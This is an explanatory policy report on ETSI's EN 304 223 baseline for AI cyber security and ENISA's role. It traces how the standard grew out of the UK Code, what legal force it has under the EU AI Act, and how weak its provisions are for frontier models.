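# ETSI and ENISA baselines for securing AI models, and what they specify for frontier models

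## Baselines, threat catalogues and security specifications

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, writes technical standards for protecting artificial intelligence from attack, while ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, writes guidance and reports on threats to it. The best known of these texts is ETSI's European Standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It covers almost everyone who builds or runs an AI system, from small firms that adapt somebody else's model to companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It excludes only academics who build systems purely for research and do not plan to deploy them. It is disputable whether texts this broad are precise enough for frontier developers. Judging this requires some vocabulary from information security and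 European standardisation.

### Theft, tampering and misuse of access

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

An attacker who steals a model copies its weights. The developer keeps the original, may not notice the theft and cannot get the copy back. Many of a commercial model's safeguards, such as input and output filters, logs and the power to close a customer's account, are separate from the weights, so a thief can run the copy without them.

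Tampering changes how a model behaves but leaves it in place. An intruder can alter the weights directly or add corrupted material to the training data (data poisoning). Misuse of access requires no break-in, because the attacker opens an account and sends requests through the application programming interface (API), the channel other software uses to reach the model. Some attackers want harmful answers, while others send huge numbers of queries to work out how the model is built.

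A defence against one of these problems often does not help with another. Encrypted storage hinders a thief but does not protect against a poisoned web page that the developer collected. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes when anyone alters the file, exposes tampering but does not make copying harder. A query limit slows a hostile customer but does not affect an administrator with access to the storage.

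*Recital 115* of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, draws some of these distinctions. It lists accidental leakage, unauthorised release, circumvention of safety measures, unauthorised access and model theft as separate concerns. It does not name tampering, which has to fit under the general word "cyberattacks". It names weights, algorithms, servers and data sets as things to secure.

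### ETSI and ENISA

ETSI is a non-profit association based in Sophia Antipolis, France. EU law designates it as one of three European standardisation organisations, alongside CEN and CENELEC (ETSI, *The Standards Ecosystem*, 2023). Its members are organisations, and the delegates on its technical committees normally represent their employers, not countries. The committees seek consensus before resorting to votes. One of them, the Technical Committee Securing Artificial Intelligence, produced EN 304 223.

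In a technical report comparing the AI Act with its own work programme, ETSI (2025) acknowledged that it does not control how anyone applies a standard after publication. It also treated the act's penalties as largely outside its remit, because a standards body can only offer technical means that lower a company's risk of a penalty.

ENISA is an EU agency with a Management Board and an Executive Director (ENISA, 2026). Its current mandate comes from the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. It supports the member states, acts as secretariat for the network of national computer security incident response teams, and issues reports and guidance. It does not adopt European Standards or enforce the AI Act. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models under the Act through its AI Office.

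ENISA's role may grow under a new Cybersecurity Act that the Commission proposed in January 2026. ENISA would issue early alerts and help companies recover from ransomware, according to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity Act* page. Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Unveils Cybersecurity Overhaul with Proposed Update to Cybersecurity Act* also lists assessing harmonised standards among the proposed roles, but not enforcing the AI Act. Member states' governments were still examining the proposal when the Council of the EU drew up its *Progress report* (2026). Analysts at the think tank interface consider it unresolved whether ENISA should become an operational body in its own right or remain mainly a support body.

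### ETSI's document types and verbs

ETSI publishes several types of document, four of which matter for AI security. A reader who confuses them can mistake an explanation for an obligation. The table lists them in ascending order of weight, following ETSI's *Standards, Specifications and Reports*.

| Document type | What it contains | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Group report (GR) | Explanation only | The Industry Specification Group that wrote it |
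| Technical report (TR) | Explanation only | The technical committee that wrote it |
| Technical specification (TS) | Technical requirements, for cases where speed matters | The technical committee that wrote it |
| European Standard (EN) | Requirements for adoption as national standards | The national standards organisations, after a technical committee has drafted it |

Material in one type of ETSI document can later move to a type that requires wider agreement. For example, ETSI's Industry Specification Group on AI security published a vocabulary of AI threats as a group report in January 2022, and a technical specification later replaced it. A European Standard takes longest because the most people must agree on it. Once it is approved, national standards bodies must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any existing national standard that conflicts with it.

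The verb in each numbered provision determines its force. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and allows "must" only in quotations from other texts. An organisation that claims conformity has to meet every "shall" that applies to it but does not have to follow a "should". Under EN 304 223, for example, developers shall put every released model through a security assessment but should use independent testers, so a developer that relies entirely on its own staff can still conform. ETSI's technical reports contain no requirements of their own, and its report on the AI Act leaves "shall" out of the list of verbs it defines.

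ETSI's *A Guide to Writing World Class Standards* (2014) also tells drafters that a requirement should be necessary, unambiguous, complete, precise, well structured, consistent and testable. "Complete" means that readers can understand the requirement without making assumptions. "Testable" means that there is an obvious way to show that a product or organisation complies. The guide also tells drafters to let implementers choose how to meet the requirement. A requirement for a radio or a network protocol can easily follow all these rules, since an engineer can measure the signal however the manufacturer produced it. Security is harder to measure from outside, so a drafter who leaves the method open may write a requirement that nobody can test.

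### Harmonised standards and the duty in Article 55

A harmonised standard is a European Standard that the Commission has requested in support of a particular EU law. ETSI cannot create one on its own initiative. Once its reference has appeared in the EU's Official Journal, organisations that follow the standard gain a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming they meet the law. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), this applies to both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, but only for the obligations the standard covers.

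Harmonised standards exist because legislators often write in general terms. ETSI's drafting guide gives the example of a law requiring that equipment not injure its user, for which the harmonised standard supplies the engineering detail.

The AI Act is similarly general about the security of the most capable models. Article 55(1)(d), in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires providers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities could have a significant impact on the EU market, through its reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The cybersecurity requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended other parts of the act, left it unchanged.

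Neither the article nor Recital 115 contains a measure of "adequate". Until a harmonised standard is published, Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice, such as the EU's 2025 code for general-purpose models. Providers that follow neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. In May 2025, ETSI was not preparing any harmonised standards for the AI Act because the Commission had sent its request to CEN and CENELEC. ETSI developed EN 304 223, a voluntary standard, under its own work programme.

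### Four kinds of text

Writers on AI security use words such as "standard", "framework" and "baseline" loosely. This section distinguishes four kinds of text because readers can use them for different things.

A baseline is a minimum set of security requirements for every organisation in scope, whatever its size or risk. ETSI states this purpose in EN 304 223. Under one of its provisions, developers whose model weights could be confidential "shall put proportionate protections in place". A start-up and a frontier developer can both meet this requirement with very different protections. The wording is deliberately broad because a minimum that only the richest companies could meet would be useless to the others.

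ENISA uses the term "threat landscape" for a structured account of the assets, threats and attackers in a field. It helps security teams think of attacks they might have missed, but it imposes no obligations. Not every ENISA report that mentions AI is about attacks on AI. In November 2026, for instance, Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reported on how attackers use AI rather than on how to protect a model.

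A good-practice framework collects and sorts methods that specialists recommend, and points to further documents. One example is ENISA's 2023 *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*, which ETSI lists among the references for EN 304 223. Users choose the practices that suit them, so two organisations can follow the same framework faithfully and end up with defences of very unequal strength.

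A security specification is precise enough that two engineering teams working from it separately would build comparable defences, and an outside inspector could judge whether they pass. Its writers can take attackers from a threat landscape, controls from a good-practice framework and minimum requirements from a baseline, but they still have to make the decisions that those texts leave to the reader.

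### Six questions for a security specification

Those decisions come down to six questions:

1. Which asset does the text protect?
2. Which attacker does it protect the asset against, with what skills, money and access?
3. Which control, meaning which technical or organisational measure, does the defender use?
4. At what strength must the control work?
5. How does someone check that it does?
6. When must the defender raise the level of protection?

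In this invented example, a developer has a frontier model whose weights fill 2,000 gigabytes. Its entire security policy is "Protect the weights." An engineer encrypts the file on the main storage system and reports the job done. Nobody can say the engineer is wrong, even though unencrypted copies remain on other machines and any administrator can fetch the key. The developer then rewrites the policy to answer all six questions.

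| Question | Answer in the invented specification |
|---|---|
| Which asset | Every full or partial copy of the weights, including copies saved during training and copies in the memory of the servers that run the model |
| Which attacker | A criminal group of ten skilled people working for a year; any one employee acting alone, administrators included |
| Which control | Encryption of all stored copies; a cap on the data that leaves the servers holding weights; approval by two employees for any use of the key or change to the cap; a weekly review of outgoing traffic |
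| At what strength | No more than 20 gigabytes leave those servers per day, so that a usable copy takes at least 25 days to extract |
| How checked | Once a year, outside testers with an administrator's account try to extract a dummy file of 500 gigabytes; the developer passes if its staff stop them before they have all of it |
| When raised | Before the release of any model that can break into a company network unaided, and whenever a usable copy shrinks below 500 gigabytes |

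The answers depend on one another. Because the list of attackers includes a lone administrator, encryption is not enough, and the developer also needs the two-person approval rule. How well the daily cap protects the weights depends on how often staff review traffic. At 20 gigabytes a day, copying out the full 2,000-gigabyte file would take 100 days. But a thief can store the weights less precisely and accept a slightly worse model. If that shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, copying it out would take 25 days. A weekly review would give staff at least three chances to notice in that time, whereas with a monthly review the whole copy could leave between two reviews.

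The specification does not cover poisoned training data or hostile customers. It also leaves out state intelligence services, which have far more people and patience than the criminal group. A regulator who considers those services a realistic threat can point to the second row of the table and ask for a change.

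## How a UK code became a European standard, and what legal force it has

The UK government wrote nearly every provision of EN 304 223 and published them as a voluntary code in January 2025. ETSI reissued them as a technical specification in April, and Europe's national standards bodies approved them as a European Standard in December. The wording hardly changed, so the standard largely reflects choices the UK government made in 2024.

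### ETSI's reports and the 2023 guidelines

ETSI had worked on AI security for years by then. Between December 2020 and June 2023, its Industry Specification Group published nine group reports on subjects including data supply chains, countermeasures, hardware and deepfakes. ETSI lists them in TR 104 065, its technical report on the AI Act.

ETSI then moved the subject to its Technical Committee Securing Artificial Intelligence, which can issue technical specifications and draft European Standards. The committee's first document on the list dates from January 2024. By May 2025 it had replaced seven of the nine group reports, five with technical reports and two with technical specifications. The minimum set of security requirements for everyone who builds or runs an AI system came from the UK, not from any of these seven replacements.

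It started from guidelines for secure AI development that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in November 2023. Nineteen international partners endorsed them, according to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the trade association techUK, names the guidelines and the UK Code as the two documents EN 304 223 builds on. The standard still cites the guidelines under seven of its 13 principles.

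### The UK consultation and its objectors

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology consulted on a draft code from 15 May to 9 August 2024. It proposed publishing a voluntary code and then using it as the basis for a global standard at ETSI. The *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of the 116 who answered the question about this plan, 80% agreed with it, 11% opposed it and 9% did not know.

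The 11% amounts to about 13 respondents, who objected for different reasons. Some saw no need for a new standard, while others thought a voluntary code too weak and wanted the government to make its requirements mandatory immediately. Some respondents also preferred work in other standards bodies, or by the US and the EU, to a new standard at ETSI. The government replied that ETSI gives industry a key role, publishes its standards free of charge and usually works fast. It did not pursue mandatory requirements, citing the level of support for its own plan.

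A more revealing disagreement was over whether the draft had enough detail to improve the security of AI systems. Of 107 respondents, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. The UK government described the 45% as a majority, although it was less than half. Even among those who said yes and commented, the most common request was for more detail, including sub-provisions and guidance on implementation.

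The government declined to add sub-provisions because it did not want the code to be prescriptive. Instead, it commissioned the company Kainos to write a separate implementation guide, particularly for small and medium-sized firms. ETSI kept this split, with the requirements in the standard and most of the practical detail in a non-binding technical report.

The code covered frontier models from the start, but in the same response the government promised separate legislation with binding requirements for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI systems. The consultation also asked about further cybersecurity risks, such as those linked to frontier AI, and 46% of 99 respondents had some to raise. The government used the answers for the code's new introduction, but the published introduction does not mention frontier models, and no provision applies specifically to them.

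### What the government changed after the consultation

The revised code was stricter than the draft in some places. It required developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they share, which the draft had only recommended. A new thirteenth principle covered the transfer and disposal of models and data. The government also added the provision that requires developers to protect confidential model weights proportionately. The draft had no provision devoted to the theft of weights, a central worry for frontier developers.

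The government loosened other parts of the text. It removed fixed time periods from the staff training requirements and changed the provision on being able to restore the system to a known good state from a "shall" to a "should". It also cut back the provisions on security testing. Some respondents had found them too prescriptive because there was no international framework for red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

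The UK government reported that it had made continuous monitoring of system infrastructure a "shall" provision in response to feedback. However, the published code uses "should", and ETSI copied that word into both of its versions. An organisation can therefore conform to EN 304 223 without monitoring its infrastructure continuously.

### From the UK Code to EN 304 223

The government published the UK Code on 31 January 2025. ETSI's technical specification, TS 104 223, followed in April and kept all 13 principles. The table compares the two texts and the later European Standard where readers might expect substantive differences.

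| Point of comparison | UK Code, January 2025 | TS 104 223, April 2025 | EN 304 223, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks through an API | Developers "shall apply controls that mitigate attacks" | Same wording | Same wording |
| Testing before deployment, under Principle 10 | Organisations "should also consider" it | A note that it "is to be considered" | Same note |
| Roles under the EU AI Act | None | Developers can be providers; system operators can be deployers or providers | Same |
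| Publications cited | Pointers at the head of most principles | 21 listed as necessary for applying the document | Listed as useful but not required for conformity |
| Guidance on assessing conformity | None | None | Pointer to TS 104 216 |

Most of ETSI's edits in the technical specification adapted a British policy document for international readers. For example, ETSI changed "UK consumers" to "consumers" and widened the definition of system operators to include those who only maintain an AI system. It also left out the UK government's table of common cases, which classed firms that sell other companies' models without developing or deploying them as unlikely to be in scope.

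ETSI also introduced two faulty cross-references. The provision on sensitive data refers to clause 5.2.3 "for details on securing data", but that clause is about the software supply chain and has no such details. The next provision refers to clause 5.2.2 for rules on open source, which has none. Both errors are still in the European Standard.

### What the national vote changed

ETSI put a draft to the national standards bodies in a procedure that ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. In Lithuania, for instance, the public could comment on the draft from 25 September to 24 November. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December, the day the procedure closed. National bodies had "extensively reviewed" the text, according to ETSI's announcement as carried in SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026).

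That review left the numbered provisions as they were in the technical specification. ETSI rearranged the introduction, tidied the scope and added the reference to TS 104 216, its specification for assessing conformity. The committee may have made these edits before the draft went out, in which case the vote changed even less of the text. The vote did change the text's status, because national standards bodies now had to adopt it as a national standard.

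The only difference that could affect an assessment is how the two documents treat other publications. The technical specification listed 21 other documents as necessary for applying it, including ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and the 2023 beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous model capabilities. It is hard to see how a small firm could have conformed to OpenAI's internal policy. EN 304 223 lists the same documents as background reading, which is more sensible but also means that nobody can use them to read a stricter requirement into a vague provision.

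One of the UK Code's references to itself survived both rounds of editing. The stakeholder table in EN 304 223 explains that end-users are a separate group because "the voluntary Code has placed expectations" on developers and others. The standard does not identify this code or list it among its references. Readers who don't know this history might mistake it for the G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which is listed.

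The UK government promised to update its code and implementation guide to mirror ETSI's versions, but in March 2026 its website still carried the January 2025 text. The delay matters little to developers, because the provisions are nearly identical and an organisation that meets every "shall" in the UK Code should also meet those in EN 304 223.

### What national adoption means

The timetable in EN 304 223 gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. Several adopted it early. The standard has been valid in Estonia since 31 December 2025, and Slovenia followed in January 2026. Serbia, which is not an EU member, adopted it on 31 March.

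These duties fall on the standards bodies, not on companies. A national standard remains voluntary, so a developer in Tallinn had no more obligation to follow EN 304 223 on 1 January 2026 than in the month before. The obligation to withdraw conflicting standards does not apply to laws, regulations or government codes such as the UK's.

The standard can still become binding in other ways. A customer can write it into a contract, and one of its provisions encourages this by recommending that developers and system operators make sure their external providers adhere to it. Legislators could also refer to it in a law, but in May 2026 the Estonian catalogue entry for the standard still listed "None" under related directives or regulations.

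A citation in the EU's Official Journal would give the standard more weight under the AI Act. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission reviews a standard it has requested before citing it. This review matters because adoption by a standards body doesn't guarantee quality. *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, by adamleonsmith, says these bodies could in theory adopt a standard that is blank or wrong.

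ETSI wrote EN 304 223 without such a request, and there is no good evidence that the Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal (OJ). One commercial catalogue lists ETSI's earlier technical specification as "Citation in the OJ (auto-insert)", but this looks like an automatic entry. The catalogue also marks the document as "Not Published", although ETSI published it in April 2025. A technical specification could not be a harmonised standard in any case.

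In the front matter of the technical specification, ETSI declined to warrant that the document "conforms to any law". The European Standard omits this disclaimer, and the omission could also mislead a careful reader. It probably reflects a new template rather than a legal judgement about this standard, because the disclaimer was part of a general notice that ETSI also printed in TR 104 065.

### Why the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC

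ETSI TR 104 065 does not explain why the Commission sent its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC, so any explanation has to be inferred from the circumstances.

One of these is that a suitable committee already existed. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. ETSI's specialist group was older, but it dealt only with security. The act's requirements for high-risk systems also cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight, and a committee for AI as a whole was better placed to handle them together.

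Governance may also have played a part, since companies from around the world participate directly in ETSI's committees. ETSI mentions recent changes to its voting and participation rules for work requested by the EU, which suggests that this issue had been sensitive.

By agreement, ETSI and JTC 21 can each nominate experts to attend the other's meetings. ETSI also sees nothing to prevent JTC 21 from citing ETSI documents in its standards. If JTC 21 cited EN 304 223 in a standard and the Commission then cited that standard, parts of ETSI's text could gain legal effect indirectly.

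Even this might not help with frontier models. A recital in the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes* ties harmonised standards to high-risk AI systems, a category defined mainly by how people use a system. But Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, whatever their use, so a harmonised standard written for high-risk systems would not settle what "adequate" cybersecurity means under that article.

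### ETSI's mapping to the AI Act

ETSI published TR 104 065 in May 2025, a month after TS 104 223. TR 104 065 matches ETSI's documents to the AI Act article by article. It presents TS 104 223 as a way for organisations to prepare their products for any applicable regulation, including the AI Act.

Its table links most of the 13 principles to the act's articles on high-risk systems. Principle 2, on secure design, corresponds to Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. ETSI considers its text much more detailed than the act on what developers and system operators have to do. The comparison is fair but limited, since it is easy to be more detailed than a general legal article.

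Article 55 does not appear in that table. ETSI treats the articles on general-purpose models as a group and refers back to its mappings for earlier chapters, because it considers that these articles mostly extend earlier rules to models outside the high-risk category. This omits the specific cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d), so a frontier developer will not find the corresponding ETSI provisions in TR 104 065.

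In its entry for Article 56, on codes of practice, ETSI notes that it developed TS 104 223 from the UK Code after a public consultation involving many EU and global stakeholders. This does not make the UK Code an Article 56 code, because that article concerns codes drawn up at EU level with the help of the AI Office. If ETSI means the UK's consultation, the EU's share was also small. Of the 72 organisations that disclosed where they had their headquarters, 7%, or about five, were in Europe outside the UK, though some trade associations also represented members elsewhere.

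ETSI calls the mapping in TR 104 065 indicative and warns that conforming to a listed document does not give complete assurance of meeting the intent of the corresponding article. Providers can use the mapping to find relevant ETSI documents, but not as proof of compliance.

### What a provider can rely on under Article 55(2)

Of the three routes to compliance that Article 55(2) offers providers of systemic-risk models, EN 304 223 fits only one.

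| Route | Place of EN 304 223 |
|---|---|
| A code of practice under Article 56 | None: neither the standard nor the UK Code is such a code |
| A harmonised standard | None without a request and a citation |
| Other adequate means | Can form part of the evidence |

A provider that follows the EU Code of Practice can use EN 304 223 to organise its security work, but its compliance depends on the measures in the EU code. A provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard can submit a conformity assessment against EN 304 223 to the Commission. The assessment would show, for example, that the provider keeps an inventory of its assets, controls access to its API and has an incident plan.

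On the protection of weights, the same assessment would show only that the provider had judged its measures proportionate. The Commission would still have to decide whether they were adequate for a model with systemic risk. To show that they were, the provider would have to explain which attackers it had prepared for and how well its defences had held up in tests, and EN 304 223 sets no threshold for either.

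## What the 72 provisions of EN 304 223 require

The 72 numbered provisions of EN 304 223 fill only six of its 16 pages. Most are one or two sentences long. They specify which security problems to deal with, but rarely how well an organisation has to deal with them.

### Scope and roles

The standard covers AI models and systems, including those that use deep neural networks, as generative AI does. It deals with attacks on these systems, not harm they might cause while working normally. In the consultation on the UK Code, many suggestions for new provisions concerned ethics, bias and safety. According to the UK Government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), officials left these out because the code was about security. As a result, EN 304 223 has no provision on testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

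ETSI divides the people and organisations involved into five groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy one within their infrastructure or maintain it. Data custodians control access to the data, look after its integrity and set policies for its use. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. ETSI defines the last group, affected entities, as people and technologies "not directly affected" by a system. Read literally, that includes almost everyone, but ETSI presumably means those affected indirectly.

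One organisation can belong to several groups. A company that trains a frontier model and runs it for customers is both a developer and a system operator. It is normally a data custodian too, because it decides which staff can use the training data.

### Thirteen principles in five phases

ETSI arranges the 13 principles by stage of an AI system's life, from design to disposal. The table counts the provisions by their leading verb. For each principle, it also gives the requirement that would probably take a frontier developer the most effort, though that choice is a matter of judgement.

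| Phase and principle | Shall | Should | Most demanding requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design: 1. Awareness of threats | 4 | 1 | Train developers in secure coding and system design for AI (5.1.1-2.2) |
| Design: 2. Secure design | 8 | 1 | Design and build AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures (5.1.2-2) |
| Design: 3. Threats and risks | 5 | 2 | Repeat threat modelling and risk management when a new or changed setting creates security risks (5.1.3-1.1) |
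| Design: 4. Human responsibility | 1 | 4 | Where human oversight serves as a risk control, build, verify and maintain technical measures to support it (5.1.4-3) |
| Development: 5. Assets | 6 | 1 | Keep a comprehensive inventory of assets and the connections between them (5.2.1-1) |
| Development: 6. Infrastructure | 5 | 1 | Separate development and tuning from other work, and keep non-public training data inside those environments (5.2.2-3) |
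| Development: 7. Supply chain | 6 | 0 | Re-run evaluations on any released model the organisation intends to use (5.2.3-3) |
| Development: 8. Documentation | 3 | 3 | Document where public training data came from, how the developer obtained it and how the model uses it (5.2.4-2) |
| Development: 9. Testing | 2 | 4 | Test every released model, application and system as part of a security assessment (5.2.5-1) |
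| Deployment: 10. Communication | 4 | 1 | Tell end-users where and how the operator will use, access and store their data (5.3.1-1) |
| Maintenance: 11. Updates | 2 | 2 | Have contingency plans for security risks, particularly those that no update can fix (5.4.1-1.1) |
| Maintenance: 12. Monitoring | 1 | 3 | Log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) |
| End of life: 13. Disposal | 2 | 0 | When transferring or sharing ownership of a model or training data, involve data custodians and securely dispose of the assets (5.5.1-1) |
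| Total | 49 | 23 | |

Forty of the 49 requirements concern design and development. The maintenance phase, when most attackers would encounter a finished model, has three requirements and five recommendations.

The figure of 49 slightly overstates how much the standard requires, because four of these provisions contain a "should" as well as a "shall". The most important is 5.1.3-1, which requires developers and system operators to analyse threats and manage security risks. It only recommends that their threat modelling address AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). A developer could leave out all three and still meet the requirement.

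Eleven of the 49 requirements begin with "if" or "where" and apply only when a condition holds. These conditions usually hold for frontier developers, who offer an API, train on public data and connect their models to other systems. But an organisation can avoid 5.1.4-3, the only requirement under Principle 4, by not listing human oversight among its risk controls.

Read literally, 5.1.2-2 may be the hardest provision in the standard to meet. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs. This seems to include jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), and probably no frontier model withstands all of them. Provision 5.1.3-4 states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. That is hard to reconcile with ETSI's (2026) launch announcement, in which the committee's chair, Scott Cadzow,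 told organisations they could have "full confidence" in secure AI systems. Depending on how strictly an assessor reads "withstand", every frontier developer might have to fail, or any developer that had made an effort could pass.

### Duties of a company that trains and runs its own model

Ten of the 49 requirements apply to developers alone, and 11 apply to system operators, either alone or with some help from developers. A frontier developer that serves its own model has to meet all of these, as well as the requirements that apply to both groups or to organisations in general.

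Some of the operator's duties would affect how frontier developers treat their customers. Provision 5.2.3-4 requires a system operator to tell end-users before it updates a model, which rules out silently replacing the model behind a chatbot. Provision 5.1.3-2 requires developers to tell system operators about AI security threats that the developers cannot resolve, and operators have to pass this on to end-users. A company in both roles therefore has to tell its users about threats it cannot resolve, although details of the risks and their potential impact are only recommended.

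Businesses that build products on a frontier model's API would normally count as system operators too. The frontier developer then has to notify these businesses of security updates and give them what they need to inform their own end-users.

Combining the developer and operator roles also removes a check. When one company develops a model and another deploys it, the developer tests the model under 5.2.5-1, and the operator, which has its own reasons to look for faults, tests the system again under 5.2.5-2. If a frontier developer deploys its own model, the same staff can carry out both tests.

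### Provisions specific to AI

Much of the standard would suit any software company. *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024), the trade association techUK's response to the UK consultation, gives the requirement for an incident management plan as an example of a principle that applies to all software. Most techUK members wanted the government to promote existing standards and add only what AI needed. Several provisions do add requirements specific to AI.

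Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others, so that recipients can check the files they download. The draft UK code had mentioned "hashes or signatures", but the final provision mentions only hashes. Hashes offer weaker protection than signatures, because an attacker who can replace a file on a download site may also be able to replace the hash beside it. A digital signature is harder to forge because it depends on a secret key. Neither helps if somebody poisoned the model before release, since both would be generated from the poisoned file.

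Provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers to document where public training data came from, because they often discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If someone later reports that a web page contained poisoned text for two weeks in March, the developer needs the page's address and the time of collection to check whether it collected the page in those weeks. Provision 5.2.4-2.1 only recommends recording these details. A developer that recorded only the name of a large web archive could argue that it had met the requirement, but it could not make this check.

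Provision 5.2.2-2 requires developers that offer an API to outsiders to apply controls against attacks through it. ETSI's example is rate limiting, which slows attempts to reverse engineer a model. It can also slow poisoning if the model learns from user input.

Provision 5.2.3-3 requires organisations that use somebody else's model to re-run evaluations themselves instead of relying only on the publisher's results. This can apply to frontier developers too, for example when they use another company's model to filter training data. ETSI does not specify which evaluations to run or which results should rule a model out.

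Provision 5.1.2-6 matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks in other software. Developers and operators may give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and they must assess the risks of granting them. For example, an assistant that reads a calendar should not also be able to delete files. This limits the damage if an attacker takes control through indirect prompt injection, in which the model reads instructions hidden in a web page or document. The standard's introduction names indirect prompt injection as a risk distinctive to AI, but no provision mentions it.

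### Testing and monitoring

Principles 9 and 12 cover the search for weaknesses and the detection of attacks. Of their ten provisions, seven are recommendations.

One of these, 5.2.5-2.1, is to use independent security testers with relevant technical skills. In 2024, techUK reported a large deficit in testing skills, which could justify leaving this provision optional. The UK Government then commissioned a study of the British market, which found a significant number of firms offering services that matched parts of the code. Even if there is a shortage, it is a better excuse for a small company than for a frontier developer, which can afford scarce specialists.

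Provision 5.4.2-1 requires system operators to log system and user actions, but 5.4.2-2 only recommends that they analyse the logs. An operator could therefore record an attack for weeks without anybody noticing. The logs would still help investigators, which is one of the purposes the standard gives for them, but by then an attacker may already have stolen the weights or copied the model's behaviour over a long campaign.

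Provision 5.4.2-3 recommends monitoring a system's internal states where this would help with security. In a neural network, these are the numbers it calculates between receiving an input and producing an output, and patterns in them may reveal an attack that the output does not. Requiring this of everyone would be unreasonable, because a firm that uses a model through another company's API cannot see the model's internal states. But the standard also only recommends it for frontier developers, who have access to the internal states of the models they run.

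Provision 5.4.1-2 also recommends, but does not require, that developers treat major updates as new versions and test them again. Because 5.2.5-1 requires a security assessment of all released models, a developer can treat testing as optional by describing a change as an update rather than a new model. techUK pointed out that the draft did not define "major" or state who would monitor this, and ETSI's version doesn't either.

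### Outside standards, cost and research

All 25 of the standard's references are only background reading, so none of the controls in them is binding. This affects provision 5.2.2-1, on access to APIs, models and data, which requires developers and system operators to evaluate their access control frameworks and "identify appropriate measures". Without a binding catalogue of controls for an assessor to check against, the organisation decides what is appropriate. The provision does not require it to put the measures in place, although 5.2.1-2 separately requires processes and tools for securing assets. ETSI's later specification for AI computing platforms is more definite. It prohibits remote access to root-level accounts, which have full control of a machine, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026).

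Provision 5.1.3-1.3 requires system operators to apply controls to the risks they have identified, but allows them to take into account "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Operators can therefore decide how much protection to buy against each risk. They must still meet the other requirements, so they cannot stop logging because storage is expensive, for example.

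There are good reasons for letting organisations decide how much risk to accept. They cannot remove every risk, and in information security managers normally decide which ones to accept. techUK's members had also asked for freedom to apply the code according to their own risks. But a company's tolerance reflects mainly what the company stands to lose. If criminals steal a frontier model and use it to attack hospitals, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision. An assessor can check that the operator followed its own risk policy, but the provision gives no grounds for objecting that the policy accepts too much risk.

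The exclusion for systems that are never deployed applies only to academics. A company that trains a model and never sells it is not an academic, so under the wording it remains in scope. It could still argue that academics are excluded because their systems are never deployed, and that the same reason covers its unreleased models.

The definition of end-users counts against that argument for many internal models. It includes employees who use a model for any purpose, so a model that helps a company's engineers write software has end-users even if no customer sees it. On this reading, the company has to include the model in a security assessment under 5.2.5-1 before giving the engineers access. It is less clear whether this requirement covers an experimental model that only the researchers building it run, although its weights may be just as valuable to a thief.

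### General or prescriptive wording

The UK government deliberately kept the provisions general, partly because of the cost to businesses. When it asked organisations whether the code would affect them financially or otherwise, 62% of the 65 that answered said yes, though very few gave figures. Detailed requirements would probably be hardest on small firms without a security team. The government also deleted a draft provision under Principle 1 so that the code would stay relevant as technology changed.

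*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, supports some of this reasoning. It acknowledges that specific rules can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking, but says they also give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce. It concludes that frontier AI regulation should probably become more rule-based over time. The paper assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, which supports general wording where a regulator does the judging. Under a voluntary standard, the company itself or an assessor it has hired may do the judging instead.

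Industry was divided over the draft. techUK told the government that it lacked the detail and practical advice a standard needs, and that it was unclear how anyone would assess adherence. In the same response, techUK also warned that a provision on separate computing environments might be too prescriptive.

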